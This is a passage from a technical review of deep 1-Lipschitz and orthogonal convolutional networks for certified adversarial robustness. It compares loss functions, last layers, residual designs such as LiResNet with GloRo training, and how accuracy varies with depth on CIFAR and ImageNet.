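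Direct updates are awkward for convolutions. ProjUNN-T, a 2022 method for training unitary matrices, works on the convolution's Fourier representation. In its survey of existing layers, *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (Boissin et al., 2025) lists ProjUNN-T's filters as covering the whole image. It also lists the implementation as unable to change the number of channels or the resolution, both of which a LipConvnet has to change.

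Boissin and colleagues kept explicit filters and aimed to reduce the computation instead. Earlier orthogonal layers mostly halve the resolution by rearranging pixels into channels, which leaves four times as many input channels to constrain. Since orthogonalization takes time proportional to the cube of the channel count, the researchers estimate that this makes it 2⁶, or 64, times slower than using a filter that moves two positions at a time. Their adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) avoids the rearrangement by fusing two filters into one. The first is a BCOP filter, and the second is a reshaped kernel whose width equals its step, so its windows never overlap and the convolution is orthogonal if the flattened kernel is. For a 3 × 3 filter with a step of two, both are 2 × 2.

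Boissin and colleagues report that training with AOC is only 10% slower than with unconstrained layers in a realistic ImageNet setup. That makes it much more practical to train deep orthogonal networks on large images and to search for the learning rate separately at each depth. But each layer is still optimized as a product of orthogonal pieces, as in BCOP, so there is no obvious reason for AOC to improve the conditioning. Boissin and colleagues also note that 1-Lipschitz networks lack the usual scaling laws and often need massive datasets even for small problems. Faster layers can ease this difficulty only by making longer training and larger models practical.

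## Margins, fitting capacity and overfitting in deeper Lipschitz networks

Even if a gradient keeps its norm through 40 layers, its usefulness depends on the loss that produced it. In a 1-Lipschitz classifier, the loss also determines which training images the network fits, because the network can't fit all of them with wide margins.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss, converts the scores into probabilities and penalizes the network by −log p_t, where p_t is the probability of the correct class t. With two classes and a margin M, p_t = 1/(1 + e^(−M)). An ordinary network can lower this loss without improving any prediction. For example, doubling the weights of its last layer doubles every margin and lowers the loss, but leaves the decision boundary unchanged.

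For example, the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues attacked has a margin of 10.2, which gives a two-class loss of about 0.00004. Dividing all the scores by 103 would reduce the margin's average slope along the attack from 146 to the limit of √2. The predictions would stay the same, but the margin would fall to 0.1 and the loss would rise to 0.64, close to the 0.69 of a coin flip. So in principle a Lipschitz bound need not reduce clean accuracy, since any network with a finite Lipschitz constant can be rescaled to meet the bound without changing its predictions. But, as here, the rescaled network's cross-entropy can be almost as high as an untrained network's.

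Margins are also scarce. Take an image x of class t with margin M and an image x′ of class w with margin M′. Between them the gap y_t − y_w must fall from at least M to at most −M′, and it can change by no more than √2 times the distance. Dividing by √2 gives, for the certified radii r and r′,

r + r′ ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

If the network fits an odd image that lies close to another class, the neighbours lose certified radius.

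### Temperature and offset

Two parameters control how the loss spends the available margin. Let z be the vector of scores and y a vector with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The loss becomes

L = −T · log p_t, with p = softmax((z − ξy)/T).

The temperature T rescales the scores, which the network can't do itself. The offset ξ lowers the correct score during training, so an image counts as correctly classified in the loss only once its margin exceeds ξ.

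The derivative of the loss with respect to an image's margin measures how strongly training acts to increase that margin. The table gives this derivative for two classes. Its last two loss columns are for methods described below.

| Margin | T = 1, no offset | T = 0.1, no offset | T = 0.75, offset 2 | T = 1 with certificate regularization | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
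| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

At a low temperature, nearly all the gradient comes from images that are misclassified or barely classified correctly, which favours clean accuracy but leaves margins thin. With a large offset, an image with a margin of 0.2 contributes almost as much gradient as a misclassified one, so training widens margins generally but is more likely to leave hard images misclassified.

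Published networks show both ends of this trade-off. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares networks on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert's largest almost-orthogonal network, which was trained for margin, has 71.6% clean accuracy and 49.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. A 20-layer SOC network with a nonlinear last layer has 79.1% and 38.1%. The two networks also differ in layer type and size, so the training loss probably doesn't explain all of the difference in accuracy.

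### Certificate regularization

Singla and colleagues argued that cross-entropy stops enlarging margins once it becomes small, even if the network could still learn larger ones. Their remedy subtracts the certified radius from the loss:

L = cross-entropy − γ · max(M/√2, 0)

The maximum with zero matters. When they subtracted M/√2 for every image, the term pressed so hard on misclassified images that the correct ones didn't gain much margin. (The paper gives γ as 0.5 in its setup and as 0.1 with its results. The table above uses 0.1.)

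Their diagnosis depends on the scale of the scores. At T = 1, the two-class pull drops below 0.1 only at a margin of 2.2, which corresponds to a certified radius of about 1.55, eleven times the customary 36/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, few images reach that radius. The term may help simply because it adds a constant pull of γ/√2 on correctly classified images only, all of it acting on the gap to the runner-up.

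On CIFAR-10, adding the certificate regularization term to SOC networks with the learned-angle activation raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by 4.3 to 5.1 points at every depth from 5 to 40 layers. At 36/255 the gain was about one point at most, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Because the gains hardly vary with depth, accuracy still declines in the deeper networks. With the term, certified accuracy at 36/255 falls from 62.96% at 15 layers to 59.04% at 40.

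### Logit annealing

Lai and colleagues object that the regularizer switches on abruptly when an image is first classified correctly, and that images with large margins then dominate the gradient. The first objection is sound, but the second is partly an effect of how they plot the gradient. They show it with respect to p_t, where it grows without limit as p_t approaches 1. Backpropagation uses the gradient with respect to the scores, and there the regularizer's gradient is constant. It dominates only in the sense that it stays the same size while the cross-entropy gradient shrinks.

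Their logit annealing loss makes the pull fade:

L = −T · (1 − p_t)^β · log p_t

Here p includes the temperature and offset, and the usual settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The factor (1 − p_t)^β comes from the focal loss. As the table shows, the pull at a margin of 2 is about a twentieth of the pull at 0.2, so images with large margins affect training much less than images with small ones.

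They justify the design with a theorem. Let R̂ be the average training value of a loss that is 1 for margins of 0 or less, 0 for margins above τ, and linear in between. With probability 1 − δ,

R̂ ≥ P_e − 2ℜ − 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where P_e is the error rate on new images, n is the number of training images, and ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions of this kind can match random labels. For an L-Lipschitz network, ℜ is at most L/τ times the average length of an input. On this argument a 1-Lipschitz network has low complexity and can't drive the training loss down, so chasing a large margin on every image is futile.

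The theorem doesn't support this on CIFAR-10 because its bound is too large. A CIFAR-10 image with pixels between 0 and 1 has a length of nearly 30, so for τ = 0.2 the bound on ℜ is about 150, but the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1 anyway. The intuition behind the theorem may still be right, and the inequality on certified radii above supports it without any complexity measure.

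The measurements are more persuasive. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization added, and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii varied more with the regularizer than with logit annealing (a variance of 0.100 against 0.080). Lai and colleagues also tried their loss on LiResNet, a residual network with a controlled Lipschitz constant. Kai Hu and colleagues had trained that network with EMMA, a loss that adjusts the wrong classes' scores. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 35.3% to 36.6% at a radius of 36/255 and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255. All of Lai and colleagues' LipConvnets had 10 layers, so it isn't known whether the loss would reduce the decline at 40 layers.

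### Normalizing the last layer

The last layer affects margins too. Singla and colleagues divide each gap between scores by the distance between the two classes' rows in the final weight matrix W, so the certified radius for a prediction l is

r = min over i ≠ l of (f_l(x) − f_i(x)) / ‖W_l − W_i‖.

Each fraction is the distance from the features g(x), the output of the 1-Lipschitz body, to the hyperplane where classes l and i tie. The formula holds for any W, but when Singla and colleagues left W unconstrained, its rows grew long and the certificates shrank. They therefore scaled each row to length 1, which they call last-layer normalization. The rows for similar classes can then be close together, which is impossible if the rows are orthogonal.

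Certified accuracy of SOC networks on CIFAR-100 at 36/255, in per cent, changed as follows when they added their three modifications one after another.

| Layers | SOC with MaxMin | + last-layer normalization | + learned-angle activation | + certificate regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.86 | 31.93 | 32.64 | 32.99 |
| 15 | 28.81 | 33.52 | 33.97 | 34.54 |
| 25 | 28.59 | 32.87 | 34.00 | 34.09 |
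| 40 | 28.00 | 29.71 | 32.79 | 32.57 |

On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the original networks hardly changed with depth. With normalization, it rose and then fell, much as on CIFAR-10. Normalization added 4 to 5 points for most of the networks but only 1.7 at 40 layers. The orthogonal last layer had apparently lowered the accuracy of the shallower networks enough to hide a decline in the deep ones. Normalization made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where each row of the last layer must be orthogonal to only nine others.

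### A nonlinear last layer

In 2022, Singla and Feizi ran the most informative test of what limits deep orthogonal networks by putting a small nonlinear network h, with one hidden layer, on top of the SOC layers. The SOC layers don't stretch distances, so if no change of length R to the features g(x) they produce can alter h's prediction, no change of length R to the image can either. The certificate therefore requires only the distance from g(x) to the decision boundary of h. The margin doesn't give that distance, because h isn't 1-Lipschitz.

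They bound it through curvature. Let F be the difference between two of h's scores and u = g(x). The nearest boundary point v minimizes ½‖v − u‖² subject to F(v) = 0. Moving the constraint into the objective with a multiplier η gives

½‖v − u‖² + η · F(v).

For a fixed η, minimizing this expression over v gives a lower bound on half the squared distance, provided the minimum can be found reliably. If the second derivatives of F lie between m (negative) and K (positive) in every direction, the expression is convex in v for every η from −1/K to −1/m, because the quadratic term offsets any negative curvature of ηF. Any local minimum is then the global minimum. If the minimizer lies on the boundary, the distance is exact. Singla and Feizi used the smooth softplus activation in h because ReLU has no usable second derivative. They call the procedure CRC-Lip, after the curvature-based robustness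 certificate it extends.

The new head gave high clean accuracy by itself but tiny certified radii. So they changed the loss as well:

L = max over ‖v − g(x)‖ ≤ ρ of cross-entropy(h(v)) + γ · (curvature bound of h)

Training perturbs the features by the worst-case vector of length ρ and penalizes curvature, with ρ set to 36/255 for CIFAR-10. Backpropagation passes the gradient computed at the perturbed features straight to the network body, as if no perturbation had happened. The paper notes that a more principled method might do better.

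The table below gives certified accuracy at 36/255, in per cent. Every baseline uses last-layer normalization. Each later CIFAR-10 column keeps the changes from the columns before it, and the last column includes all the changes.

| SOC layers | CIFAR-10, baseline | + faster gradients | + new pooling | + nonlinear head | CIFAR-100, baseline | CIFAR-100, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
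| 6 | 60.09 | 60.12 | 62.17 | 67.13 | 32.45 | 36.05 |
| 11 | 62.82 | 62.42 | 62.02 | 66.75 | 34.33 | 36.60 |
| 16 | 62.75 | 62.52 | 63.14 | 66.99 | 34.52 | 37.50 |
| 21 | 63.31 | 62.05 | 63.25 | 66.45 | 33.99 | 38.54 |
| 26 | 62.46 | 61.91 | 60.13 | 66.28 | 32.08 | 39.27 |
| 31 | 59.65 | 58.84 | 59.17 | 66.05 | 33.08 | 38.77 |
| 36 | 57.18 | 57.58 | 56.71 | 65.94 | 30.36 | 39.01 |
| 41 | 55.74 | 56.15 | 54.22 | 65.51 | 28.53 | 38.69 |

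The new head, added last, produced most of the improvement. Faster gradient computation changed certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.3 points, and usually lowered it. The new pooling, which outputs the distance from a pair of values to a learned curve in the plane, raised certified accuracy by two points in the 6-layer network but lowered it by nearly two at 41 layers. The new head added 3.2 points at 21 layers and 11.3 at 41. It also reduced the spread across depths on CIFAR-10 from 7.6 points to 1.6, and clean accuracy at 41 layers rose from 71.33% to 78.41%.

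Since the convolutions stayed the same, much of the collapse in the baseline must come from the last layer and the loss. No experiment separates the nonlinear head from the perturbation and curvature penalty introduced with it, so it is unclear whether the last layer or the loss matters more. For a linear head with two perpendicular unit rows, the worst perturbation of length ρ lowers the margin by exactly √2·ρ, or 0.20 at the usual radius, which is the same as an offset of 0.20 in the loss. A linear head with a better loss might therefore achieve some of the gain. The nonlinear head also has more freedom than a unit-length linear layer to rescale its scores.

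I would not rely on single entries here, because Singla and Feizi ran each network once. The certified radii for CIFAR-100 could in principle be too large. The optimization was too slow for 100 classes, so they checked only the ten with the highest scores, and a lower-ranked class could have a nearer boundary.

After the repair, the CIFAR-10 curve is flat, and the 6-layer network is still best. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy rises by 3.2 points between 6 and 26 layers and then levels off, so depth helped on the harder task once the top of the network no longer limited accuracy.

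### Capacity arguments

Several authors attribute the modest accuracy of Lipschitz networks to limits on what these networks can represent. Such limits could explain why added depth brings little gain, but not why it would lower accuracy. Added BCOP, Cayley or LOT layers can act as the identity (SOC layers can't quite), so a 40-layer network can compute anything its 20-layer counterpart can. If the deeper network is less accurate, the cause must be training or generalization.

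In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that, under mild conditions on the data and the model, a model with p parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly √(nd/p) to fit n noisy data points in d dimensions with error below the noise level. A smooth fit therefore takes about nd parameters, far more than a fit with no smoothness requirement. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, while SOC LipConvnets have between 17 and 39 million filter weights. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the theorem leaves constants unspecified and real images vary in fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

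Limited capacity does not explain the depth curves, because it wrongly predicts that deeper LipConvnets, which have more weights, should do better. A larger parameter count also does not guarantee higher certified accuracy. In the comparison by Lai and colleagues, two 1-Lipschitz networks with 236 million parameters certify 64.4% and 64.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 36/255, while the 20-layer SOC network with the nonlinear head certifies 66.5% with 40 million.

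Klas Leino argued in 2023 that piecewise linear networks, which include every network built from linear layers and MaxMin, need capacity to represent a robust boundary and then more capacity to make the certificate tight around it. For a square in the plane, for example, the largest of the four signed distances to its sides is a 1-Lipschitz function made of four linear pieces, and its zero line is the square. Outside a corner, along the diagonal, this function grows at a rate of only cos 45°, or 0.71, so it certifies 71% of the true distance. The same construction certifies 92% for an octagon and 98% for a 16-sided polygon. A smooth function could match the distance around the corner exactly.

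Both the softplus head and the larger gain from depth on CIFAR-100 once the head was added fit Leino's argument. But MaxMin networks gain linear pieces with every layer, so the problem he describes should shrink as plain networks deepen. Leino doubted that larger models would solve it, because they might generalize worse.

Prach and Lampert showed in 2023 that MaxMin, like every piecewise linear activation with two segments, restricts which one-dimensional functions a 1-Lipschitz network can represent. Such a network can't represent a zigzag that rises, falls and rises again with slope 1 or −1 throughout. We can treat the input line as a strip of paper. Each linear layer must keep the strip's length to preserve the slope, so it turns the strip rigidly. Each MaxMin pair folds space along a crease and leaves everything on one side of it. The zigzag's final rise passes straight through the height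 at which the first rise turned back, so there is strip on both sides of the supposed crease. The last MaxMin therefore can't have made that turn, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier one.

This doesn't contradict the universality of GroupSort networks, which Anil and colleagues proved under a different limit on the weights, but it shows that their theorem can't carry over to orthogonal layers with MaxMin if the representation must be exact. It's less clear how much this limits a classifier. Image classes don't obviously require zigzags of full slope, and the 2022 results show that the same MaxMin layers could reach considerably higher accuracy than they had before.

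### Overfitting and generated images

The opposite problem is a network that fits its training images too closely. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described a version they called robust overfitting, in which networks trained against attacks kept becoming more robust on training images while their robustness on test images declined. In certified networks, the corresponding symptom is that clean accuracy rises with network size while certified accuracy falls. This can happen because clean accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary an image is on. A larger network can bend its boundary around a few odd training images, which may put more test images on the correct side but also brings the boundary closer to other images and reduces their certified radii.

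The 10-layer LipConvnets that Lai and colleagues trained on Tiny-ImageNet with SOC show a faint version of this pattern. Doubling the initial width from 32 to 64 channels raised clean accuracy from 38.0% to 39.3%. Certified accuracy rose from 26.5% to 27.3% at 36/255 but fell from 11.3% to 11.2% at 108/255, a change well within noise. In the deep SOC networks on CIFAR-10, by contrast, clean accuracy fell along with certified accuracy.

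Experiments with extra training data give stronger evidence of overfitting. In 2024, Kai Hu and colleagues added images generated by diffusion models to the training set. Lai and colleagues trained LiResNet with and without such images.

| Dataset | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 81.0% → 87.0% | 69.8% → 78.1% | 42.9% → 53.1% |
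| CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 53.0% → 61.0% | 40.2% → 48.4% | 19.2% → 26.5% |
| ImageNet | 2 million | 47.3% → 50.9% | 35.3% → 38.4% | 16.9% → 18.9% |

Adding generated images raised accuracy at 36/255 by 8 points on both CIFAR datasets, which is hard to reconcile with a network too rigid to fit its data. If training and test accuracy were both low for lack of capacity, more images of the same kind would change little. By Bubeck and Sellke's count, a smooth fit of the whole CIFAR-10 training set needs about 80 times as many parameters once the generated images are included, yet the same architecture became much more accurate on test images.

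Generated images added only 3 points on ImageNet. It has 25 times as many real images as CIFAR-10, so there is less overfitting to reduce, and it was given fewer than two generated images per real one, compared with 80 for CIFAR-10. The comparisons aren't perfectly controlled. On CIFAR, Lai and colleagues added 768 generated images to each batch of 256 real ones, so every update averaged over four times as many images, and they dropped weight decay because it no longer helped.

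For plain orthogonal networks, the only hint that extra data changes how performance varies with depth comes from the pseudo-labelling experiment of Xu and colleagues, in which 500,000 extra images roughly halved SOC's decline between 20 and 30 layers. Training networks of 5 to 40 layers with several million generated images, and recording training accuracy at each depth, would show how much of the decline is due to overfitting.

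## Residual connections and the linear residual block

BCOP layers collapsed in a 40-layer LipConvnet but trained well in a ResNet-34, which has residual connections and no Lipschitz bound. That suggests giving certified networks residual connections too, but adding a block's input to its output raises the Lipschitz bound. If g is 1-Lipschitz and r(x) = x + g(x), then

‖r(x₁) − r(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ ≤ 2‖x₁ − x₂‖,

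so each block has a constant of at most 2. Twelve blocks have a bound of 2¹² = 4,096. To certify a radius of 36/255, the network would then need a margin of about 818, where a 1-Lipschitz network needs 0.20.

In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue that this bound is loose. It is tight only if the block's input and output point the same way in the direction the block stretches most, and random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. But the most-stretched direction isn't random. Suppose g is an orthogonal matrix Q that rotates some plane by an angle θ. In that plane, x + Qx is 2cos(θ/2) times as long as x, which is close to 2 when θ is small. A large random orthogonal matrix rotates different planes by nearly every possible angle, so it almost certainly has a plane where the bound of 2 is nearly exact.

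Most of the looseness in the 4,096 bound comes from stacking blocks. A typical vector is nearly perpendicular to its image under Q, so one block multiplies its length by about √2, and 12 blocks multiply it by about 64. To reach 4,096, every block would have to double the length of the same vector as it passes through.

### Averaging the two paths

The simplest repair, which Xu and colleagues used in their LOT networks, is to output (x + g(x))/2. That restores the bound of 1 but shortens the gradient. If g has an orthogonal Jacobian Q and a gradient u of length 1 arrives from above, the block passes back (u + Qᵀu)/2, whose squared length is

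(1 + ⟨u, Qu⟩)/2.

The inner product ⟨u, Qu⟩ is the cosine of the angle between u and Qu. The gradient keeps its full length only if Qu = u, meaning the layer leaves u unchanged. If u and Qu are perpendicular, the block halves the gradient's squared length. Twelve such blocks leave 2⁻¹² of the squared length, or 1/64 of the length, which is the same ratio as the earlier 64 to 4,096.

Twelve averaged blocks keep at least half the gradient's length if the angle between u and Qu is no more than about 39° in each block. With 40 blocks, the limit is about 21°. Averaged blocks therefore preserve gradients only when they change the features little. The LOT networks started this way because their layers were initialized as the identity.

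Trockman and Kolter use residual blocks that compute αf(x) + (1 − α)x, with α learned between 0 and 1. If the gradient u and its image Qu under the orthogonal map are perpendicular, each block multiplies the gradient's squared length by α² + (1 − α)². Even with α at 0.1 or 0.9, only 30% of the gradient's length would remain after 12 such blocks.

Their nine-layer Cayley network with these blocks reached 81.70% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.17% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at a radius of 36/255. The seven-layer plain network, trained with the same input normalization, reached 79.87% and 62.02%. Despite this gain under attack, Trockman and Kolter could not improve certified accuracy with residual networks, and they give no certified figures for them. This would be expected if the residual network's function were much flatter than its Lipschitz bound, since attacks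 depend on the actual slope and certificates depend on the bound. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two networks also differ in size and in how they reduce the resolution.

They also tried Fixup, an initialization method for training deep residual networks without batch normalization, and saw no significant improvement. One reason they suggest is that orthogonal layers already have dynamical isometry. If so, poor initialization was not why the residual networks failed.

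### A residual block that is one convolution

LiResNet, the network that Lai and colleagues retrained with their own loss, avoids the problem by leaving the activation out of the residual branch. Its linear residual block is

r(x) = x + Conv(x),

with MaxMin after the sum. A conventional block has two or three layers in the branch, with activations between them. Here both paths are linear, so their sum is a single convolution. If the branch has filter W, the whole block has filter W + Δ, where Δ is the filter that copies its input: a 1 at the central position from each channel to itself, and 0 elsewhere.

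The gain is easiest to see in a filter one pixel wide that rotates a pair of channels by 90°. In a residual block that computes this rotation, the branch must compute the rotation minus the identity, which has a norm of √2. Adding the bounds of the two paths gives a Lipschitz bound of 1 + √2, or about 2.41, for each block and about 39,200 for a stack of 12. Measured as a single convolution, each block has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and so does the stack.

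Hu and colleagues measure the largest singular value of W + Δ by power iteration, which starts from an arbitrary vector, applies the convolution and then its transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector's component along the most-stretched direction grows fastest, so the vector turns towards that direction, and the factor by which the convolution stretches the vector approaches the largest singular value.

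On CIFAR, a first convolution (the stem) reduces the image to a 16 × 16 grid, and every residual block keeps that resolution and the same number of channels. A convolution and a dense layer (the neck) then turn the features into a 2,048-dimensional vector, and a last layer, whose weight matrix has rows of unit length, computes the class scores.

### GloRo training

Nothing in a linear residual block makes it orthogonal, or even 1-Lipschitz. LiResNet controls its constant through the loss, with a method called GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, introduced. They add one artificial class, written ⊥, to the real ones. If the network prefers class j, the score of ⊥ is

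y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (y_i + ε · K_ji).

Here ε is the radius to certify and K_ji bounds how fast the gap between the scores of classes j and i can change. In LiResNet, K_ji is the distance between the two classes' rows in the last layer, multiplied by the product of the largest singular values of all the earlier layers. So y_⊥ is the highest score another class could reach, relative to class j, anywhere within the radius. The prediction is certified if class j's score is higher than y_⊥; otherwise the network outputs ⊥ and abstains.

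Training treats ⊥ as a class that is never correct, so an image without a certificate adds to the loss even if the network classifies it correctly. Gradient descent can lower that loss by widening the gap between the scores or by reducing the Lipschitz bound.

GloRo needs no hand-set temperature, because larger weights raise both the gaps and the bounds, so training can set the scale. Power iteration normally needs many steps to converge, but Leino and colleagues keep its vector from one training step to the next, so a few iterations per step are enough while the weights change slowly. The estimate can be slightly too low during training, which is harmless as long as they run the iteration to convergence before certifying. GloRo training took at most 50% more memory than ordinary training.

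Like spectral normalization, though, the penalty acts only on each layer's largest singular value, so the others can shrink. For a trained CIFAR-10 network with eight weight layers, Leino and colleagues computed an upper bound of 15.8 and a lower bound of 11.0 on the Lipschitz constant. The upper bound, which they used for certification, was therefore at most about 1.4 times the true constant. For a Tiny-ImageNet network with ten layers, the upper bound was 12.5 and the lower bound was 5.9.

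### EMMA loss

GloRo's original loss has a weakness when there are many classes, because the score of ⊥ depends only on the nearest rival class, so each update pushes only one class away. Another class may then become the nearest rival, and the next update pushes that one away instead. Hu and colleagues found that early in training, the nearest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of Tiny-ImageNet images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

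Their replacement, EMMA (efficient margin maximization), raises the score of every wrong class at once. For the correct class y and a wrong class i, let

κ_i = (f_y − f_i) / K_yi

be the radius already certified against class i. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy after adding ε̃_i · K_yi to each wrong score f_i, where ε̃_i is κ_i cut off below at 0 and above at ε. Backpropagation treats ε̃_i as a constant.

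If class i beats the correct class, the added term is zero and the loss optimizes plain accuracy. If the correct class is ahead by less than the full radius, the added term equals the gap between the two scores, so the loss treats them as tied. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the margin then has magnitude 0.5, regardless of the margin. Beyond the full radius, the added term stops growing and the gradient shrinks as the margin widens.

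Hu and colleagues compared EMMA with a fixed offset, which always adds the full ε · K_yi. The fixed offset regularized the network more strongly, so they had to weaken the data augmentation or reduce the training radius to avoid underfitting. The networks then overfitted, with a wider gap between clean and certified accuracy. Even with EMMA, they train for a larger radius than they certify, raising the target from a tenth of 36/255 at the start to twice 36/255 halfway through training.

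The loss accounts for little of LiResNet's advantage. Compared with the older GloRo loss, it added 0.1 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100 to a 12-block LiResNet. On Tiny-ImageNet the gain was 1.2 or 1.5 points (the paper gives two values for the same network). Replacing the plain network with a LiResNet of the same depth and width added about 7 points on CIFAR-10 under either loss.

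### Three architectures at three depths

The comparison that bears most directly on depth uses 256 channels, GloRo training and EMMA for three kinds of network. In the plain network each block is a single 3 × 3 convolution. The conventional residual block has two convolutions with MaxMin between them, and a learned multiplier on the branch that starts at zero. The third network is LiResNet. Certified accuracy at 36/255, in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets:

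| Dataset | Blocks | Plain | Conventional residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0 (77.9) | 60.3 (74.2) | 65.5 (79.9) |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2 (72.5) | 60.0 (74.0) | 66.3 (80.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | did not converge | 60.1 (73.9) | 66.6 (81.0) |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5 (51.8) | 33.5 (48.4) | 37.2 (53.6) |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0 (50.6) | 33.5 (48.1) | 37.8 (54.2) |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | did not converge | 33.6 (48.2) | 38.0 (54.3) |

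The plain network does well at 6 blocks, loses nearly 5 points on CIFAR-10 at 12 blocks, and fails to train at greater depths. From 6 to 12 blocks, LiResNet's lead grows from 1.5 points to 7.1, mostly because the plain network gets worse. LiResNet itself improves by only 0.8 points.

Hu and colleagues write that the conventional residual network also gets worse with depth, but in their figures its performance hardly changes. It trains without trouble at 18 blocks, which contain 36 convolutions, but it performs worse than a plain network with half as many convolutions in its blocks, by 3.7 points at 6 blocks. The loose bound explains both the small effect of depth and the lower performance. If GloRo has to add the constants of the two paths, 18 blocks can have a total bound of 2 only if each branch has a constant of about 0.039. Such branches can barely change the features, so adding more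 of them achieves almost nothing. The branch of a linear residual block can be as large as the task requires, because the bound depends only on the norm of the sum.

A side experiment by Hu and colleagues gave a similar result. They built networks modeled on the vision Transformer but replaced attention, which has no Lipschitz bound, with fixed learned weights for mixing positions. When they also replaced the conventional residual blocks between the mixing steps with linear ones, certified accuracy rose from 62.6% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.7% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100.

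None of these networks is orthogonal by construction, so the table doesn't show what a residual connection would do for SOC or BCOP. It is relevant to whether orthogonal layers outperform layers that only bound the norm once networks get deep, which Trockman and Kolter left open. The plain GloRo network, counting its stem, neck and last layer, had lost several points at 16 layers and couldn't train at 22. Plain SOC networks were at or near their best at 15 and 20 layers. The training methods differ too much for a firm conclusion, but orthogonality seems to have allowed somewhat deeper networks.

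### Out to 40 layers

Hu and colleagues then extended LiResNet to 36 blocks, or 40 layers, at the same width. Certified accuracy at 36/255, in per cent:

| Blocks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.5 | 37.2 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 66.3 | 37.8 | 30.3 |
| 18 | 66.6 | 38.0 | 30.6 |
| 24 | 66.8 | 38.2 | 30.7 |
| 30 | 66.9 | 38.4 | 30.6 |
| 36 | 66.9 | 38.3 | 30.4 |

Adding depth no longer hurts performance, at least on CIFAR. Going from 6 to 18 blocks adds 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100, and going from 18 to 36 adds another 0.3 on each. On Tiny-ImageNet, performance drops slightly after 24 blocks, but the drop could be noise.

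The paper's opening chart compares LiResNet with BCOP, SOC and Cayley networks on CIFAR-100 at depths of 10 to 40 layers, and only LiResNet keeps improving with depth. The chart overstates the block's contribution because Hu and colleagues took the other networks' curves from published results instead of retraining those networks. The networks therefore also differ in loss, width and training length, with LiResNet trained for 800 epochs and the original SOC networks for 200.

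Including LOT in the chart would have made the contrast smaller. With the additions that Xu and colleagues used, LOT gained 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 between 10 and 30 layers, then declined at 40. LiResNet gained 1.0 points between 10 and 28 layers. It differs from LOT mainly in that it scored about 3 points higher and did not decline up to 40 layers.

The practical benefit was scale, because GloRo training fit into memory with 224 × 224 images, which orthogonal layers didn't easily do. A LiResNet with 12 blocks and 588 channels reached 45.6% clean and 35.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet, the first deterministic result on that dataset that Hu and colleagues knew of. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute.

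### Does the skip path carry the gradient?

LiResNet's residual block is linear, with matrix K = I + W. At any given point in training, it computes the same function as a plain convolution with matrix K and passes back the same gradient, since backpropagation multiplies by Kᵀ in both cases. Unlike the skip path in a conventional block, this one doesn't bypass an activation, because MaxMin comes after the sum. Hu and colleagues attribute LiResNet's trainability to its residual connections, which they say "facilitate better gradient propagation through the network", but this can't be literally true if a plain convolution passes back the same gradient.

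They anticipate this objection and answer that convolutions are useful even though a dense layer can represent any of them, because their restrictions help learning. The analogy is weak because a convolution can represent fewer functions than a dense layer, whereas a linear residual block can represent exactly the same functions as a convolution with the same filter size and channel count. Any benefit of the block must come from where training starts and how the weights change from there.

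Both do differ. The block that Hu and colleagues actually trained is

y = x + (1/√L) · β · Conv(x),

where L is the number of blocks and β is a learned multiplier for each channel. Suppose that each random starting convolution preserves length on average and that its output is unrelated to its input. Each block then multiplies the squared length by 1 + 1/L, and the whole stack by less than 2.72, however deep it is. The plain network has no such protection. PyTorch, the software they used, by default draws weights that shrink a random signal to about 58% of its length per convolution, which leaves 0.005% after 18. Hu and colleagues don't say whether their plain network started from those defaults.

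The factor 1/√L also makes the filter change more slowly during training. With β = 1, the gradient for W is 1/√L times the gradient for K, and a change in W moves K by 1/√L as much, so under plain gradient descent K moves 1/L as far per step. In the toy network of rotating layers, the largest usable learning rate shrank by exactly this factor. Hu and colleagues used NAdam, which rescales each parameter's step so that its size depends little on the size of the gradient. With NAdam the slowdown is closer to 1/√L, or 0.24 at 18 blocks. Under both optimizers, the steps per layer shrink automatically as a LiResNet gets deeper, which doesn't happen in a plain network.

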